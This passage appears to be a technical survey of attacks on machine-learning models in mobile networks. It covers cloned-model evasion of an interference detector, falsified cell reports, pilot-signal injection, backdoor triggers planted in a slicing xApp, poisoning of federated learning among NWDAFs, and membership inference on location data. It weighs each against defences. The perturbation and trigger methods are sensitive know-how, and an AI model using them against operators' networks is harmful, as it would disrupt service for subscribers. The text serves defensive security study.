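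The attacker first recorded the interference detector's inputs and outputs and trained clones on them. The best clone, a DenseNet neural network, matched the detector's output 99.6% of the time. The attacker then calculated changes that would mislead the clone and applied them to the real detector's inputs.

Time was the main difficulty. Calculating a single FGSM change took 4 seconds with the DenseNet clone and 1.4 seconds with a smaller one, MobileNet, while an xApp may act within a second. The attacker would have missed 87.5% of the spectrograms with the first clone and 64.5% with the second. Gajjar and colleagues therefore calculated one universal change in advance, designed to work on most inputs, and added it to every spectrogram. This removes the delay but needs a larger change, as the detector's accuracy shows:

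| Attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate change for each input, clone with the detector's own design | 54.8% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Separate change for each input, DenseNet clone | 91.8% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| One universal change, DenseNet clone | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |

At an ε of 0.1, an attacker who knows the detector's design does serious damage, while the universal change does almost none. By 0.5, the universal change makes the detector worse than random guessing. Comparing attacks by ε alone slightly understates the universal change's effectiveness, because it altered the values less on average at the same limit. In the radio test, Gajjar and colleagues used a universal change from the MobileNet clone. The detector missed the jammer, throughput fell and errors rose. An attack that used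 the same clone to calculate each change separately was often too late.

The same study also tested an attack on a power-saving rApp, which switches extra cells on and off depending on how busy an area is. The rApp used city-wide traffic readings taken every 15 minutes, so the attacker had plenty of time. A universal change with an ε of 0.5 produced the attacker's chosen answer in 68.8% of attempts and a wrong answer of any kind in 90%. In an emulated network, the attack turned off two of six extra cells at a busy hour. Users of those two cells moved to the cell that provides basic coverage, and total throughput dropped.

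*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on traffic steering, using the O-RAN Software Community's steering xApps connected to a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones. The attacker was a company that operates one of the cells and earns money for each phone it serves. It knew how the steering process worked and could alter its own reports. It trained a substitute for the model that predicts quality of experience, then searched for small changes to its reports that would move a prediction into a better category, for example from "average" to "good".

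The cell served an average of 4.27 phones when its reports were accurate and 10.61 when it attacked, about two and a half times as many. (Aizikovich and colleagues call this "248.5% greater", but that is the ratio, and the increase is 148.5%.) Nearly all the extra phones came from one neighbour, whose average fell from 14.34 to 8.21. When two cells attacked at once, their combined share of all phones rose from 27% to 50%.

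The experiment shows that a cell can benefit from false reports, but it is less clear that the cell had to calculate them so carefully. Aizikovich and colleagues compare the attack with honest reporting but not with simple exaggeration of a similar size, so some of the gain may come from false reporting alone. They also count phones without measuring how much service the moved customers lost.

Aizikovich and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues on attacks against traffic steering by reinforcement learning. At worst, input changes calculated with projected gradient descent (PGD) cut coverage by 50%, and jamming cut it by 25%.

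### Hiding a fault in a time series

Operators' fault-detection models usually take time series as input, such as a cell's dropped-call rate measured every 15 minutes. ETSI warns that small changes to such a series can make a model classify a fault as normal operation with high confidence. The error then spreads to the systems that act on the model's output.

FGSM is poorly suited to altering a series of readings unnoticed, because it moves every reading by the full ε, up or down, and can leave a sawtooth that an engineer would notice on a chart. ETSI points to smooth changes instead, in which neighbouring readings move by similar amounts. Suppose a fault raises the dropped-call rate, giving five successive readings of 1.0, 1.1, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.1%. Changes of −0.4, +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4 percentage points give 0.6, 1.5, 2.6, 3.6 and 2.7%, which looks odd. Changes of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4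 and −0.4 points give 0.9, 0.9, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.7%, which could be the result of an ordinary busy afternoon. The attacker still has to find a smooth change that moves the model's output across its threshold, which is harder than finding a jagged one because there are fewer smooth changes to choose from.

An attacker who alters the inputs to a model that predicts equipment failures can hide a real warning, which leads to a breakdown later, or create a false one, which sends engineers to the wrong place during another attack. ETSI applies the same reasoning to handovers, where altered time series could send phones to worse cells, and to forecasts of which customers will leave, where an overly optimistic prediction costs the operator revenue. ETSI bases these claims on general research into time series and gives no measurements from an operator's monitoring system.

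### Attacks sent over the air

An attacker who can write to a database can set a reading to an exact value, such as 0.38. An attacker using a transmitter has less control over the reading, because they can only add a signal to the one already in the air, and the radio path changes the added signal before it reaches the receiver.

Reflections and distance weaken the signal and shift its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, the wavelength is about 8.6 centimetres, so making the path 4.3 centimetres longer inverts the signal. Had the three readings in the example been raw signal values, an inverted attack would have moved them to (0.62, 0.28, 0.32) and raised the score from 0.16 to 0.352, making the alarm harder to suppress.

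Many models work on a short, fixed part of the transmission, so the attacker's signal has to arrive during that part and at the right frequency. The attacker's power is also limited, and its effect depends on how much reaches the receiver, so a weak transmitter close to a phone can do more than a strong one behind a building.

The receiver then adjusts the signal's strength and lines up its timing before the data reaches any model. According to *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), a study of models that sense people through Wi-Fi signals, these steps make it intractable to calculate the worst possible over-the-air attack by the usual methods. The study instead alters the data after the receiver has processed it. This gives an upper limit on the damage, and a transmitted attack may do much less.

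#### Channel feedback and beams

A base station with many antennas can aim a beam at a phone if it knows the channel, meaning how the radio path alters the signal from each antenna. When uplink and downlink use different frequencies, the phone has to estimate the downlink channel from known signals, called pilots, that the base station transmits, and then send the estimate back. In the learned version of this feedback, a neural network on the phone compresses the estimate into bits and another at the base station reconstructs it.

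*Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (2020), an early study of attacks on channel feedback, considers an attacker who knows the neural networks and adds a signal to the compressed data on its way to the base station. It compares the effect of this signal with that of noise at the same power. The attack is less promising when the feedback is digital, because the base station can use error checking to reject damaged bits and request them again.

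Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, attack the pilot signals that the phone uses to estimate its channel. The phone compresses the wrong estimate correctly and sends it without bit errors, so the error check finds nothing. The attacker knows the neural networks and the pilots, but not the current state of the radio path to the phone from either the base station or itself. It has only statistics about its own path, and trains a signal generator over many simulated paths so that the attack works on average.

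The simulated attacker transmits with about 40% of the energy of the real pilots. Random noise at that level leaves an error of −10.31 dB at the base station, or about 9% of the channel's energy. The attacker's calculated signal raises the error to 0.84 dB, or about 121%. A base station that assumed a channel of zero would have an error of 100%, so by this measure the attacked feedback is worse than no feedback. The attack also degrades the beams, because the base station aims them using the reconstructed channel.

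These results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The headline figure assumes that timing and frequency are synchronised during the pilots and that there is a strong direct path between attacker and phone, which makes the attacker's channel more predictable. Zhai and colleagues also cite earlier attacks on signal classifiers and on models that predict the best beam. Those attacks also account for the radio path when calculating the signal.

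#### Neural receivers

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) studies a base station receiver in which a neural network estimates each transmitted bit and a conventional decoder then corrects errors. Standard FGSM-type and PGD attacks on the whole receiver did little more harm than noise of equal power, which made it look robust.

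The attack was weak because the decoder passes its estimates through a function that flattens out for high-confidence estimates. The gradient therefore shrank by a factor of 10 to 100 with each round of decoding, leaving almost nothing to guide the attack. When Saini and colleagues calculated the attack from the bit estimates before decoding, or included the early rounds, the share of lost blocks rose by a factor of 10 to 10,000 at the same power. Two receivers with quite different designs gave the same result.

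Saini and colleagues add the signal directly at the receiver's antennas, skipping the attacker's own radio path, and assume perfect synchronisation. They don't present this as an attack that someone could carry out by radio. In the strongest version, the attacker knows the exact state of the channel. They also tested changes on channels other than the ones they had calculated them for, which is a more practical setting. There, the attack on the bit estimates worked much better than the one on the early rounds.

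#### Evidence from real radios

Both 2026 studies are simulations. For an attack with transmitted waveforms, Gajjar and colleagues cite RAFA, a 2023 project by Liu and colleagues that caused wireless classifiers to make errors without access to the system's internals. Evasion can therefore work over a radio path. But RAFA was not tested on an operator's network, and it provides little evidence about the newer models for channel feedback. The controller experiments with real radios don't fill this gap, because the radios carried the traffic and the jamming, while the model's inputs were altered in storage.

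### Defences and attackers who know them

An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the change to the input to get past it, is a harder test of a defence than the attacks that existed before it. A defence tested only against those older attacks can look stronger than it is.

#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the engineer alters training inputs as an attacker would, labels them correctly and trains the model on them along with unaltered inputs. As the model changes, the engineer calculates new attacks against it. Training takes more computation and energy, but the finished model runs no slower.

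The example detector's score is 0.16 and the absolute values of its three weights add up to 1.6, so an attacker has to move each reading by 0.16 / 1.6 = 0.1 to bring the score to zero. Adversarial training is meant to increase that distance. If it raised the distance to 0.15, the attack that moves each reading by 0.12 would fail, but one that moves each reading by 0.16 would still succeed.

Gajjar and colleagues found much the same on the interference detector. They trained it on 1,500 normal spectrograms and 10,500 altered ones, made with seven values of ε. The universal attack still worked, but it needed an average change 0.16 larger than against the undefended model. The test favoured the defence, because the altered training examples came from the same kind of clone that the attacker used. An attacker with a different clone might have found weaknesses that the training had missed.

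Zhai and colleagues ran the fairer test, retraining the feedback networks on contaminated pilots and then recalculating the attack against the retrained system. Across six conditions, the defence reduced the error by 2.40 to 3.79 dB, leaving between 58% and 42% of it. Even if the worst case above had the largest reduction, the error would still be about half the channel's energy, compared with 9% for random noise on the undefended system. The training also matched the conditions of the attack, which an operator may not know in advance.

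#### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. When distillation is used as a defence, both networks have the same design. The engineer divides the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If the raw scores for "interference" and "clean" are 4 and 0, the probabilities are about 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and about 60% and 40% at a temperature of 10. The student is trained on these more even probabilities and then runs at a temperature of 1. Engineers hope that its output will then change more smoothly when the input changes slightly.

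Chiejina and colleagues reported that, under FGSM and PGD attacks, the distilled detector was right 96% of the time with spectrograms and 98.3% with performance figures, and throughput recovered to about its normal level. Adversarial training did much worse in their tests, but they had trained that model on changes with an ε of only 0.02 and then attacked it with an ε of up to 0.1, so the comparison favoured distillation.

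Gajjar and colleagues found the opposite order with the same type of detector. Distillation increased the average change an attacker needed by only 0.05, while adversarial training increased it by 0.16. This is probably because distillation can hide the gradient without moving the point at which the model changes its answer. Suppose the example detector multiplies its score by 1,000 and converts the result to a probability. At a score of 0.16, the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow. Yet moving the three readings by 0.12 still silences the alarm. An attacker can get a usable gradient by training a clone on the detector's answers.

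Saini and colleagues' receiver unintentionally had the same weakness. Its resistance to standard attacks disappeared once they calculated the gradient a different way. The 96% and 98.3% figures are therefore good evidence that the defence works against an attacker who uses FGSM or PGD in the standard way, but weak evidence that it works against one who knows about it.

#### Detecting altered inputs

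The third approach checks the model's inputs without changing the model. Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector for false cell reports from autoencoders, networks that compress data and then try to restore it. They trained these only on genuine reports, so the networks restore genuine data well and unfamiliar data badly. The detector marks a report as untrusted if the restoration error is large. It also takes in compressed data from the other cells, because a cell that misreports its own load can't easily change what its neighbours report.

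The detector caught every malicious report in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 83.7% for isolation forest, a standard method that also caught every attack but raised far more false alarms. The detector's figures imply that about 18% of the test data was malicious and that about 1% of honest reports raised an alarm. Attacks would be much rarer in a real network. If one report in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise roughly 100 false alarms for each true one.

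Aizikovich and colleagues reduce false alarms by judging several reports together, either by majority or by requiring all of them to look suspicious. In their tests, this eliminated false alarms but let some attacks through. Under the stricter rule, an attacker who knows how the reports are judged could include one honest report in every group and never trigger the alarm, although the attacker's cell would gain fewer phones.

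The detector was not tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker would look for a change that improves the predicted quality of experience while keeping the restoration error below the threshold. A cell's operator has plenty of its own honest reports to train a copy of part of the detector on. Data from other cells would be harder to imitate, which is probably the detector's best protection unless several cells cooperate.

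A stricter threshold would stop the attack on the example detector. If the check rejected any reading that had moved by 0.09 or more since the last one, three smaller moves together could not lower the score by 0.144. But real interference also moves the readings suddenly, so the check would reject some of the inputs the detector is meant to catch. A looser check would accept those inputs, but it would also accept an attack that spreads a change over several readings, as in ETSI's smooth time series.

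## Corrupted training data and model updates (poisoning)

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts a model's training data or, when several parties train a model together, the updates they exchange. This makes the model itself faulty. Unlike the effect of evasion, the fault lasts until the operator retrains the model on clean data or replaces it.

Researchers use the word "poisoning" loosely. Gajjar and colleagues also describe their run-time tampering with stored telemetry as "data poisoning", although it did not affect the detector's training. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data in O-RAN, follows the same distinction as ETSI, using "poisoning" for attacks that alter training samples and "evasion" for attacks that alter inputs after training.

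### What the attacker wants the model to learn

An attacker who wants general degradation makes the model worse at everything, for example by scrambling the labels in the training set.

In a targeted attack, the attacker makes the model wrong about one kind of input without affecting how it handles other inputs. ETSI cites work by Nguyen and colleagues, who added particular patterns of malicious activity to training data and labelled them harmless. Anomaly detectors trained on this data consistently ignored those patterns but otherwise worked as intended.

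A backdoored model is wrong only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker chose in advance and can add at will.

Ordinary testing reveals general degradation much more readily than targeted errors or backdoors. Suppose an operator tests a model on 10,000 clean records, 50 of which concern cell C. General degradation that spoils a tenth of the answers causes 1,000 extra errors, which are hard to miss. A targeted attack that spoils every answer for cell C causes only 50, lowering accuracy by half a percentage point. A backdoor causes no extra errors unless the test data happens to contain its trigger.

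### One false report can be both evasion and poisoning

The steering loop turns its own results into training records, so a single false report can do harm twice. Suppose a phone receives cell C at −118 dBm but reports −106 dBm. The report first acts as evasion, because the model forecasts 9 megabits per second on C and the controller hands the phone over. The phone gets only 1 megabit per second, and it uses a lot of C's radio capacity because a weak signal carries fewer bits in the same time. The network then stores a record that pairs −106 dBm on C with 1 megabit per second. When the next model trains on this record, the same report also acts as poisoning.

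Evasion and poisoning can each occur alone. If the operator never trains on the record, only the evasion happens. If the phone reports its signal accurately and falsifies only the throughput it got afterwards, the handover decision is sound and only the training record is false. A plausibility check before the handover can stop the evasion, but once the record is stored, the operator has to find it, delete it and retrain the model.

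One phone usually can't change the forecast much this way. If the model simply averaged its records, and honest phones at −106 dBm got 9 megabits per second, a share s of false records reporting 1 megabit per second would lower the forecast to 9 − 8s. With 10% false records, the forecast is still 8.2. The attacker needs more than three-quarters of the records to push it below 3 megabits per second, the model's forecast on cell A. Far fewer false records are enough for a situation that honest phones rarely report, which is why backdoors take little effort to plant.

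### Why mobile networks are exposed

Much of an operator's training data comes from devices it does not control. For example, a base station can't measure the signal at a phone's antenna, so it relies on the phone to report it. The phone's credentials prove only that it has a subscription, not that its reports are accurate. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024) describes earlier work on a poisoning attack in which compromised phones authenticate with their own valid credentials and then send malicious data.

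*From Telemetry to Intelligence* warns that botnets, networks of compromised devices under one attacker's control, can falsify the measurements that models on both RICs use. At the shortest reporting interval, 100 phones can send a million reports in 20 minutes. The survey cites a proposed defence with three applications: one xApp rates each phone's risk, another looks for misbehaviour, and an rApp manages the response.

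False reports pass through several stages before they reach a model. In the O-RAN pipeline that Habler and colleagues describe, raw data goes into a large store, and a separate component validates it and prepares the training set. The component that serves predictions can also keep learning online, which leaves less time for checks.

*How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) considers attacks on live learning unlikely in O-RAN, because the O-RAN specifications require offline training before deployment and allow online training only for fine-tuning. Offline training does give the operator a chance to inspect the data, but that data still comes from live networks or outside suppliers.

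### A load balancer with a hidden trigger

ETSI gives the example of a load-balancing model with a trigger that makes it overload chosen cells. ETSI describes the attack in a single sentence, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose three cells can each carry 100 megabits per second. Demand is 90 on cell A, 60 on B and 30 on C. A sound model moves users with a combined demand of 30 from A to C, which leaves 60 on each cell.

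The attacker wants to overload B on command and chooses as the trigger three consecutive reports of exactly 37% load from D, a small neighbouring cell. The attacker inserts this pattern into 1,000 of the 100,000 training records and labels them "move traffic to B". The model learns ordinary load balancing from the other 99,000 records. It also learns the exception, because the trigger appears in almost none of those records, so little contradicts the attacker's label.

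The operator then tests the model on clean data, finds nothing wrong and deploys it. On the evening of a concert, the attacker makes cell D report 37% three times. The model moves users with a demand of 50 from A to B. B now has a demand of 110 and can't serve all of it, while C has 70 of spare capacity.

A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and an input of the running model. Someone with access only to the input could try evasion, but would have to find a weakness in the model. The backdoor attacker creates one by corrupting the training data, so the trigger doesn't have to be subtle or calculated from the model's gradient.

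ETSI recommends the same defences as for time series, which are robust training and ensembles (groups of models that vote). For fault diagnosis, it recommends training on adversarial samples to defend against both backdoors and tampered data sets. Adversarial training seems better suited to defending against evasion, because it doesn't remove poisoned data from the training set.

### A backdoored xApp on a cellular testbed

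Lacava and colleagues tested a similar attack on Colosseum, a large emulator in which real radios transmit through simulated radio conditions. Their xApp used reinforcement learning to divide 50 resource blocks (units of radio capacity) among three network slices. The backdoor was meant to cut the mobile broadband slice to three blocks, the smallest allocation available. The attacker was the supplier who trained the xApp and had full access to the model.

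The training data covered 73 hours of operation with seven base stations and 42 phones. Lacava and colleagues tried two triggers. One used values within the normal range: 19 connected phones and a power headroom of 15 (headroom is the transmit power a phone has left). The other used impossible values, such as a throughput of −2. An attack called SleeperNets, which adjusts the model's rewards after seeing how a whole training episode went, had these success rates:

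| Share of observations poisoned | Trigger within normal range | Impossible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

A higher poisoning rate did not always make the attack more successful. Lacava and colleagues suggest that at 25% the model may have learned to ignore the altered measurements. Alternatively, it may have chosen three blocks all the time, with or without the trigger, and would then have performed too poorly to deploy. TrojDRL, an older attack that changes rewards by a fixed amount, succeeded less than 1% of the time at every poisoning rate.

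They then ran the poisoned xApp on a live emulated network with 10% of observations poisoned. About 21 seconds into the test, they turned on the trigger. The slice's allocation fell from around 30 blocks to three, and its user's throughput fell by an average of 87%.

This is good evidence that a supplier can plant a working backdoor with 1% of the data, but weaker evidence that the backdoor would be hard to notice. The "normal" trigger lay within the range of the data, but no record had 19 phones, and headroom was always either 0 or 31. A check for values that never occur in practice would have caught both triggers. Lacava and colleagues recommend countermeasures such as anomaly detection but did not test any.

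### Removing the trigger or finding it first

An operator that buys an xApp may be unable to inspect or retrain its model. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) cleans the xApp's inputs instead. Network measurements tend to vary together, so untampered data occupies only a small part of the space of possible values. The defence learns that part from trusted data and maps every new input into it.

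Suppose there are two measurements and the second is always twice the first in honest data, so honest points lie on a line. A trigger changes (3, 6) to (5, 5). The closest point on the line is (3, 6), so the defence removes the trigger exactly. But if a trigger changes (3, 6) to (4, 8), the point stays on the line and the defence leaves the trigger in place.

Uddin and colleagues tested this defence against four backdoor attacks, using eight measurements over 20 time steps from Colosseum data. When the trigger lay outside the patterns of honest data, the defence restored performance completely. When the attacker changed the measurements in ways that resembled ordinary poor conditions, the defence recovered all the lost performance for one attack and at most 22.1% for the other three. An autoencoder, which can learn curved patterns as well as straight ones, recovered 94.7% to 100%.

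The trusted data has to be clean. When 10% of it was contaminated, recovery from one of the attacks fell from 99.9% to zero, because the defence had learned the trigger as part of normal operation. The defence's alarm also goes off, by design, on about 1% of honest inputs. For an xApp that decides once a second, that is about 864 false alarms a day. The tests used recorded data and an xApp with only two possible actions, and the attackers did not adapt their triggers to the autoencoder.

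Another approach is to search for the trigger before deployment. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) tries many sequences of inputs in a simulator, much as a chess program explores moves, to find one that makes the model's performance collapse. This search can find triggers that extend over many steps, which a filter on single inputs may miss. In simulated O-RAN networks with stealthy triggers, the method raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. It works without access to the model's parameters but requires a simulator that can reproduce the trigger.

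### Federated learning among NWDAFs

In federated learning, each party trains on its own data and shares only the result, so an attacker can poison the shared model without touching anyone else's data. 3GPP's *Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs*, an early Release 18 text, describes how it works in the core network:

1. An NWDAF that needs a model requests one from an NWDAF that can train models. The latter may act as the server for federated learning.
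2. The server asks selected NWDAFs in different areas, the clients, to take part.
3. Each client collects data in its own area, trains the server's model on it and reports the interim result.
4. The server combines the results into a new global model.
5. The server can report the model's accuracy to the NWDAF that requested it, which can decide that the model is good enough.
6. Otherwise, the server sends the combined model back to the clients for another round, until it reaches a limit on rounds or error.

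The usual way to combine results is to average them. With n members, whose updates are u₁ to uₙ, the global model changes by

u = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The server averages each of the model's parameters separately. If nine of ten NWDAFs honestly send +0.1 for one parameter and the tenth, an attacker, sends −1.9, the mean is (0.9 − 1.9) / 10 = −0.1, so one member in ten has reversed the direction of learning. An attacker who can guess what the others will send can produce any mean m, in this example by sending 10m − 0.9.

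*FLAegis* (2025), a defence for federated learning, distinguishes two ways to produce a bad update. In data poisoning, a member trains normally on false data, such as data with swapped labels. In model poisoning, the member writes the update directly, which allows values that no honest training would produce. Someone else might also alter a model in transit, a risk that *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* (2023) raises for models sent from a central NWDAF to local ones. Integrity protection on the connection addresses this tampering but doesn't stop a dishonest member from sending a bad update.

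### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. In the example, the median is +0.1, the same as without the attacker. Clipping, which limits every update to a maximum size, still allows the attacker some influence. With a limit of 0.2, the −1.9 becomes −0.2 and the mean is (0.9 − 0.2) / 10 = 0.07, so the model still learns in the right direction but more slowly.

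*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) compared several aggregation rules on traffic from a 5G testbed. Ten members, seven of them malicious, trained a model to tell network attacks from harmless traffic. The paper's own rule measures how far each update lies from a central point and keeps a score of each member's past behaviour.

| Rule | How it combines updates | Result in the example | Accuracy in the test by Sheikhi and colleagues |
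|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | −0.1 | 47.3% |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | +0.1 | 71.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | +0.1 | 22.9% |
| Krum | Uses the one update closest to its neighbours | +0.1 | 23.7% |
| Bulyan | Selects updates as Krum does, then takes a trimmed mean | +0.1 | 96.2% |
| Hybrid reputation | Weights members by distance and past behaviour | +0.1 if the outlier gets no weight | 98.7% |

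Both parts of the reputation rule mattered. Accuracy was 84.8% with the distance measure alone and 78.5% with past behaviour alone. Accuracy also fell to 72.6% when Sheikhi and colleagues raised the distance at which the rule rejects an update from 7 to 20. They attribute the drop to excluding honest members, but in their formula a higher limit excludes fewer updates, so the more likely cause is that the rule accepted malicious ones.

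#### Colluding members

Most of these rules assume that honest members are in the majority. If six of the ten NWDAFs send −1.9, the median is −1.9. Clipping limits the damage to −0.08, but the model still moves the wrong way.

This makes the 98.7% accuracy surprising, since seven of the ten members were malicious. The malicious updates probably didn't all change the model in the same way, because Sheikhi and colleagues gave the malicious members different attacks, such as swapped labels, random noise and reversed updates. If all seven had sent the same false update, the central point would have been that update, and the rule would have treated the three honest members as outliers. The accuracy figure also can't show whether a backdoor survived, because a backdoored model is accurate on ordinary data.

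#### Honest regions that differ

An unusual update may be correct. Suppose eight NWDAFs serve cities and each send an update of +0.1, while two serve seaside resorts and each send +0.5 because their traffic doubles in summer. The mean is 0.18 and the median is 0.1, so the resorts' updates have no effect on the median. A rule that tracks reputation could be worse, because it could still treat the resorts' NWDAFs as unreliable next year. Loosening the rule to include their updates also lets an attacker influence the model more.

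#### Slow attacks

If the attacker in the clipping example sends −0.2 instead of −1.9, the update stays within the limit and the mean is 0.07, only 0.03 less than with ten honest members. If the honest updates stay the same, after 20 such rounds the parameter has moved by 1.4 instead of 2.0. An attacker can also behave well for many rounds to build a good reputation before attacking.

*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attacker who tests each new global model the server publishes to estimate how much of the last malicious update got through, then adapts the next one. Robust aggregation relies on malicious updates looking different from the rest, so the attacker keeps them similar.

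*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robust rule can fail badly. In its experiments, 100 base stations jointly trained a forecasting model on Telecom Italia's records of internet traffic in Milan. The attacker added fake base stations, whose updates pulled the model back towards an earlier, less trained state. With the median rule, the average error was 0.211 without an attack, 0.229 with 5% fake stations and 0.258 with 10%. With 20%, it exceeded 100, the highest value the paper records.

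A minority of that size can't push a parameter's median outside the range of the honest values in a single round, so the damage probably built up over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, which discards extreme values of each parameter, withstood five older attacks almost perfectly, but their new attack still raised the error to 72.4, more than 300 times the normal level.

### Authorised members and unchecked updates

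The fake stations in Milan had to join the training before they could send any updates. Zhang and colleagues assume that joining is cheap and easy, but an operator that admits only its own NWDAFs would keep them out, and 3GPP has rules for authorising members. Authorisation doesn't check the updates themselves, so an authorised member could still send a bad one.

An intruder who takes over a genuine NWDAF also gets its credentials. An attacker can also poison an update without breaking into an NWDAF. If a botnet of phones sends false measurements in one region, the local NWDAF trains on them and sends a poisoned update, even though every participant, including each phone, is properly authorised.

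In the early 3GPP procedure, the server combines all the results it receives, and no step requires it to check them individually. The accuracy report may show general degradation, but it would not reveal a backdoor. The server also can't inspect the records behind a suspicious update, because federated learning is meant to keep them local (although updates can leak information about them).

A server can instead check each update against a small data set that it trusts, as in a rule called FLTrust. FLTrust has performed poorly on telecom data. It reached 74% accuracy in Sheikhi and colleagues' test, with large differences between runs, and failed completely against Zhang and colleagues' attack. The server's data may also not represent every region, so the problem of the seaside resorts could recur.

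### Tracing and cleaning training data

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and how it was processed, such as which phone and cell supplied it, when, and what software handled it. If an operator learns that an attacker has controlled 200 phones since March, it can delete the examples those phones supplied and retrain the model. Without provenance, it may have to discard all the data collected since March.

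Tracking provenance conflicts with subscriber privacy, because the temporary identifiers in RAN measurements protect subscribers but make it harder to connect a phone's reports over several months. Like authorisation, provenance identifies the source of a record but does not show that the record is true.

Cleaning means finding false records and removing or correcting them. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that remove records far from the average of their class or inconsistent with similar records. In the steering example, such a filter would remove a record of 1 megabit per second among many of 9. It would also remove an accurate record from a phone whose cell was briefly overloaded, even though the model needs to learn from such records too.

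Losada and colleagues tested a different method, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines the models' outputs by vote. One false record can then change at most one vote. If the vote among 15 models is 11 to 4, an attacker needs false records in at least four parts to change four votes and reverse the result.

That protection is strongest when false records are few. In the experiment, 20% of the data was poisoned, so false records almost certainly reached all 15 parts. Accuracy stayed above 80%, but some targeted errors remained. Splitting the data into more parts reduced these errors but also lowered accuracy, because each model had less data. The test used a standard collection of small photographs, so the right number of parts for network measurements is unknown. An operator would also have to train and run 15 models instead of one, and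 Losada and colleagues note that studies of such defences usually ignore the energy this takes.

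## Extraction of subscriber data and theft of models

Mobile operators train models on records of where people go and what they do online. According to *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025), the NWDAF can collect data on the volume and speed of a user's traffic, the applications that generate it and its trends over time. It can also predict where a phone will go next. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* explains that operators want these predictions so they can reserve computing capacity near a place before the phone arrives. A model trained on such data can reveal some of it to people who never had access to the records.

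### How these attacks differ from a database breach

In a privacy attack on a model, the attacker infers training data from the model's answers, its parameters or the updates sent during training. Unlike an intruder who copies stored records in an ordinary breach, the attacker may have had permission to see all of this information. The result is usually an estimate, not an exact copy. Deleting the original records doesn't remove the risk, because the model retains what it learned from them.

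Location data can also leak without any model. *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?* (2025) describes work by Ludant and colleagues, who used unencrypted 4G and 5G signalling, such as phones' reports about radio beams, to locate users to within 20 metres with 96% accuracy. None of the model defences described below would prevent this.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who has a complete record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The attacker needs a way to query the model, preferably with access to its confidence scores, because models often assign a higher probability to records they trained on than to similar new ones.

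The attacker learns only whether a person's data was used to train the model, but that can be sensitive if everyone in the training data has something in common. For example, an operator might train a model on data from phones that regularly visit a hospital, to plan network capacity there. An employer who knows an employee's daily movements could use the model to find out whether the employee is a regular visitor.

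Membership inference also works on published totals. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) defines the attack as a game in which the attacker receives a table of location totals and guesses whether one person's trace contributed to it. A fully informed attacker knows everyone else's trace. If the table shows 40 phones in cell C at 9:00 and those traces account for only 39, the remaining phone is the target's.

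One proposed defence is to train on or publish synthetic journeys, which a model generates to resemble real ones. *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility* (2025) reports that a membership attack on its synthetic journeys succeeded 50% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test measured how well a classifier could tell real training journeys from synthetic ones. A generator that copied its training data would also score 50%, because the two sets would be identical. The result therefore shows that the synthetic journeys look realistic, but provides little evidence about whether they expose anyone.

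A better test compares real journeys that were in the training data with real journeys that were not. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (2026) proposes such an attack, which measures the distance from a real journey to the closest synthetic one and infers that the real journey was in the training data if the distance is below a threshold.

### Model inversion and memorised journeys

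In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs or parameters to try to reconstruct its training data, starting with only part of a record or none of it. For example, an attacker who knows where a person lives could enter a night spent in the cell covering that home into a movement model and get a prediction of where the phone will be at 10:00.

To show that a model has leaked a person's journey, a researcher has to show that it rates that journey as more likely than equally plausible ones. A correct answer isn't enough, because if nearly everyone in a cell works at the same factory, the model would give the same answer for someone who was never in the training data.

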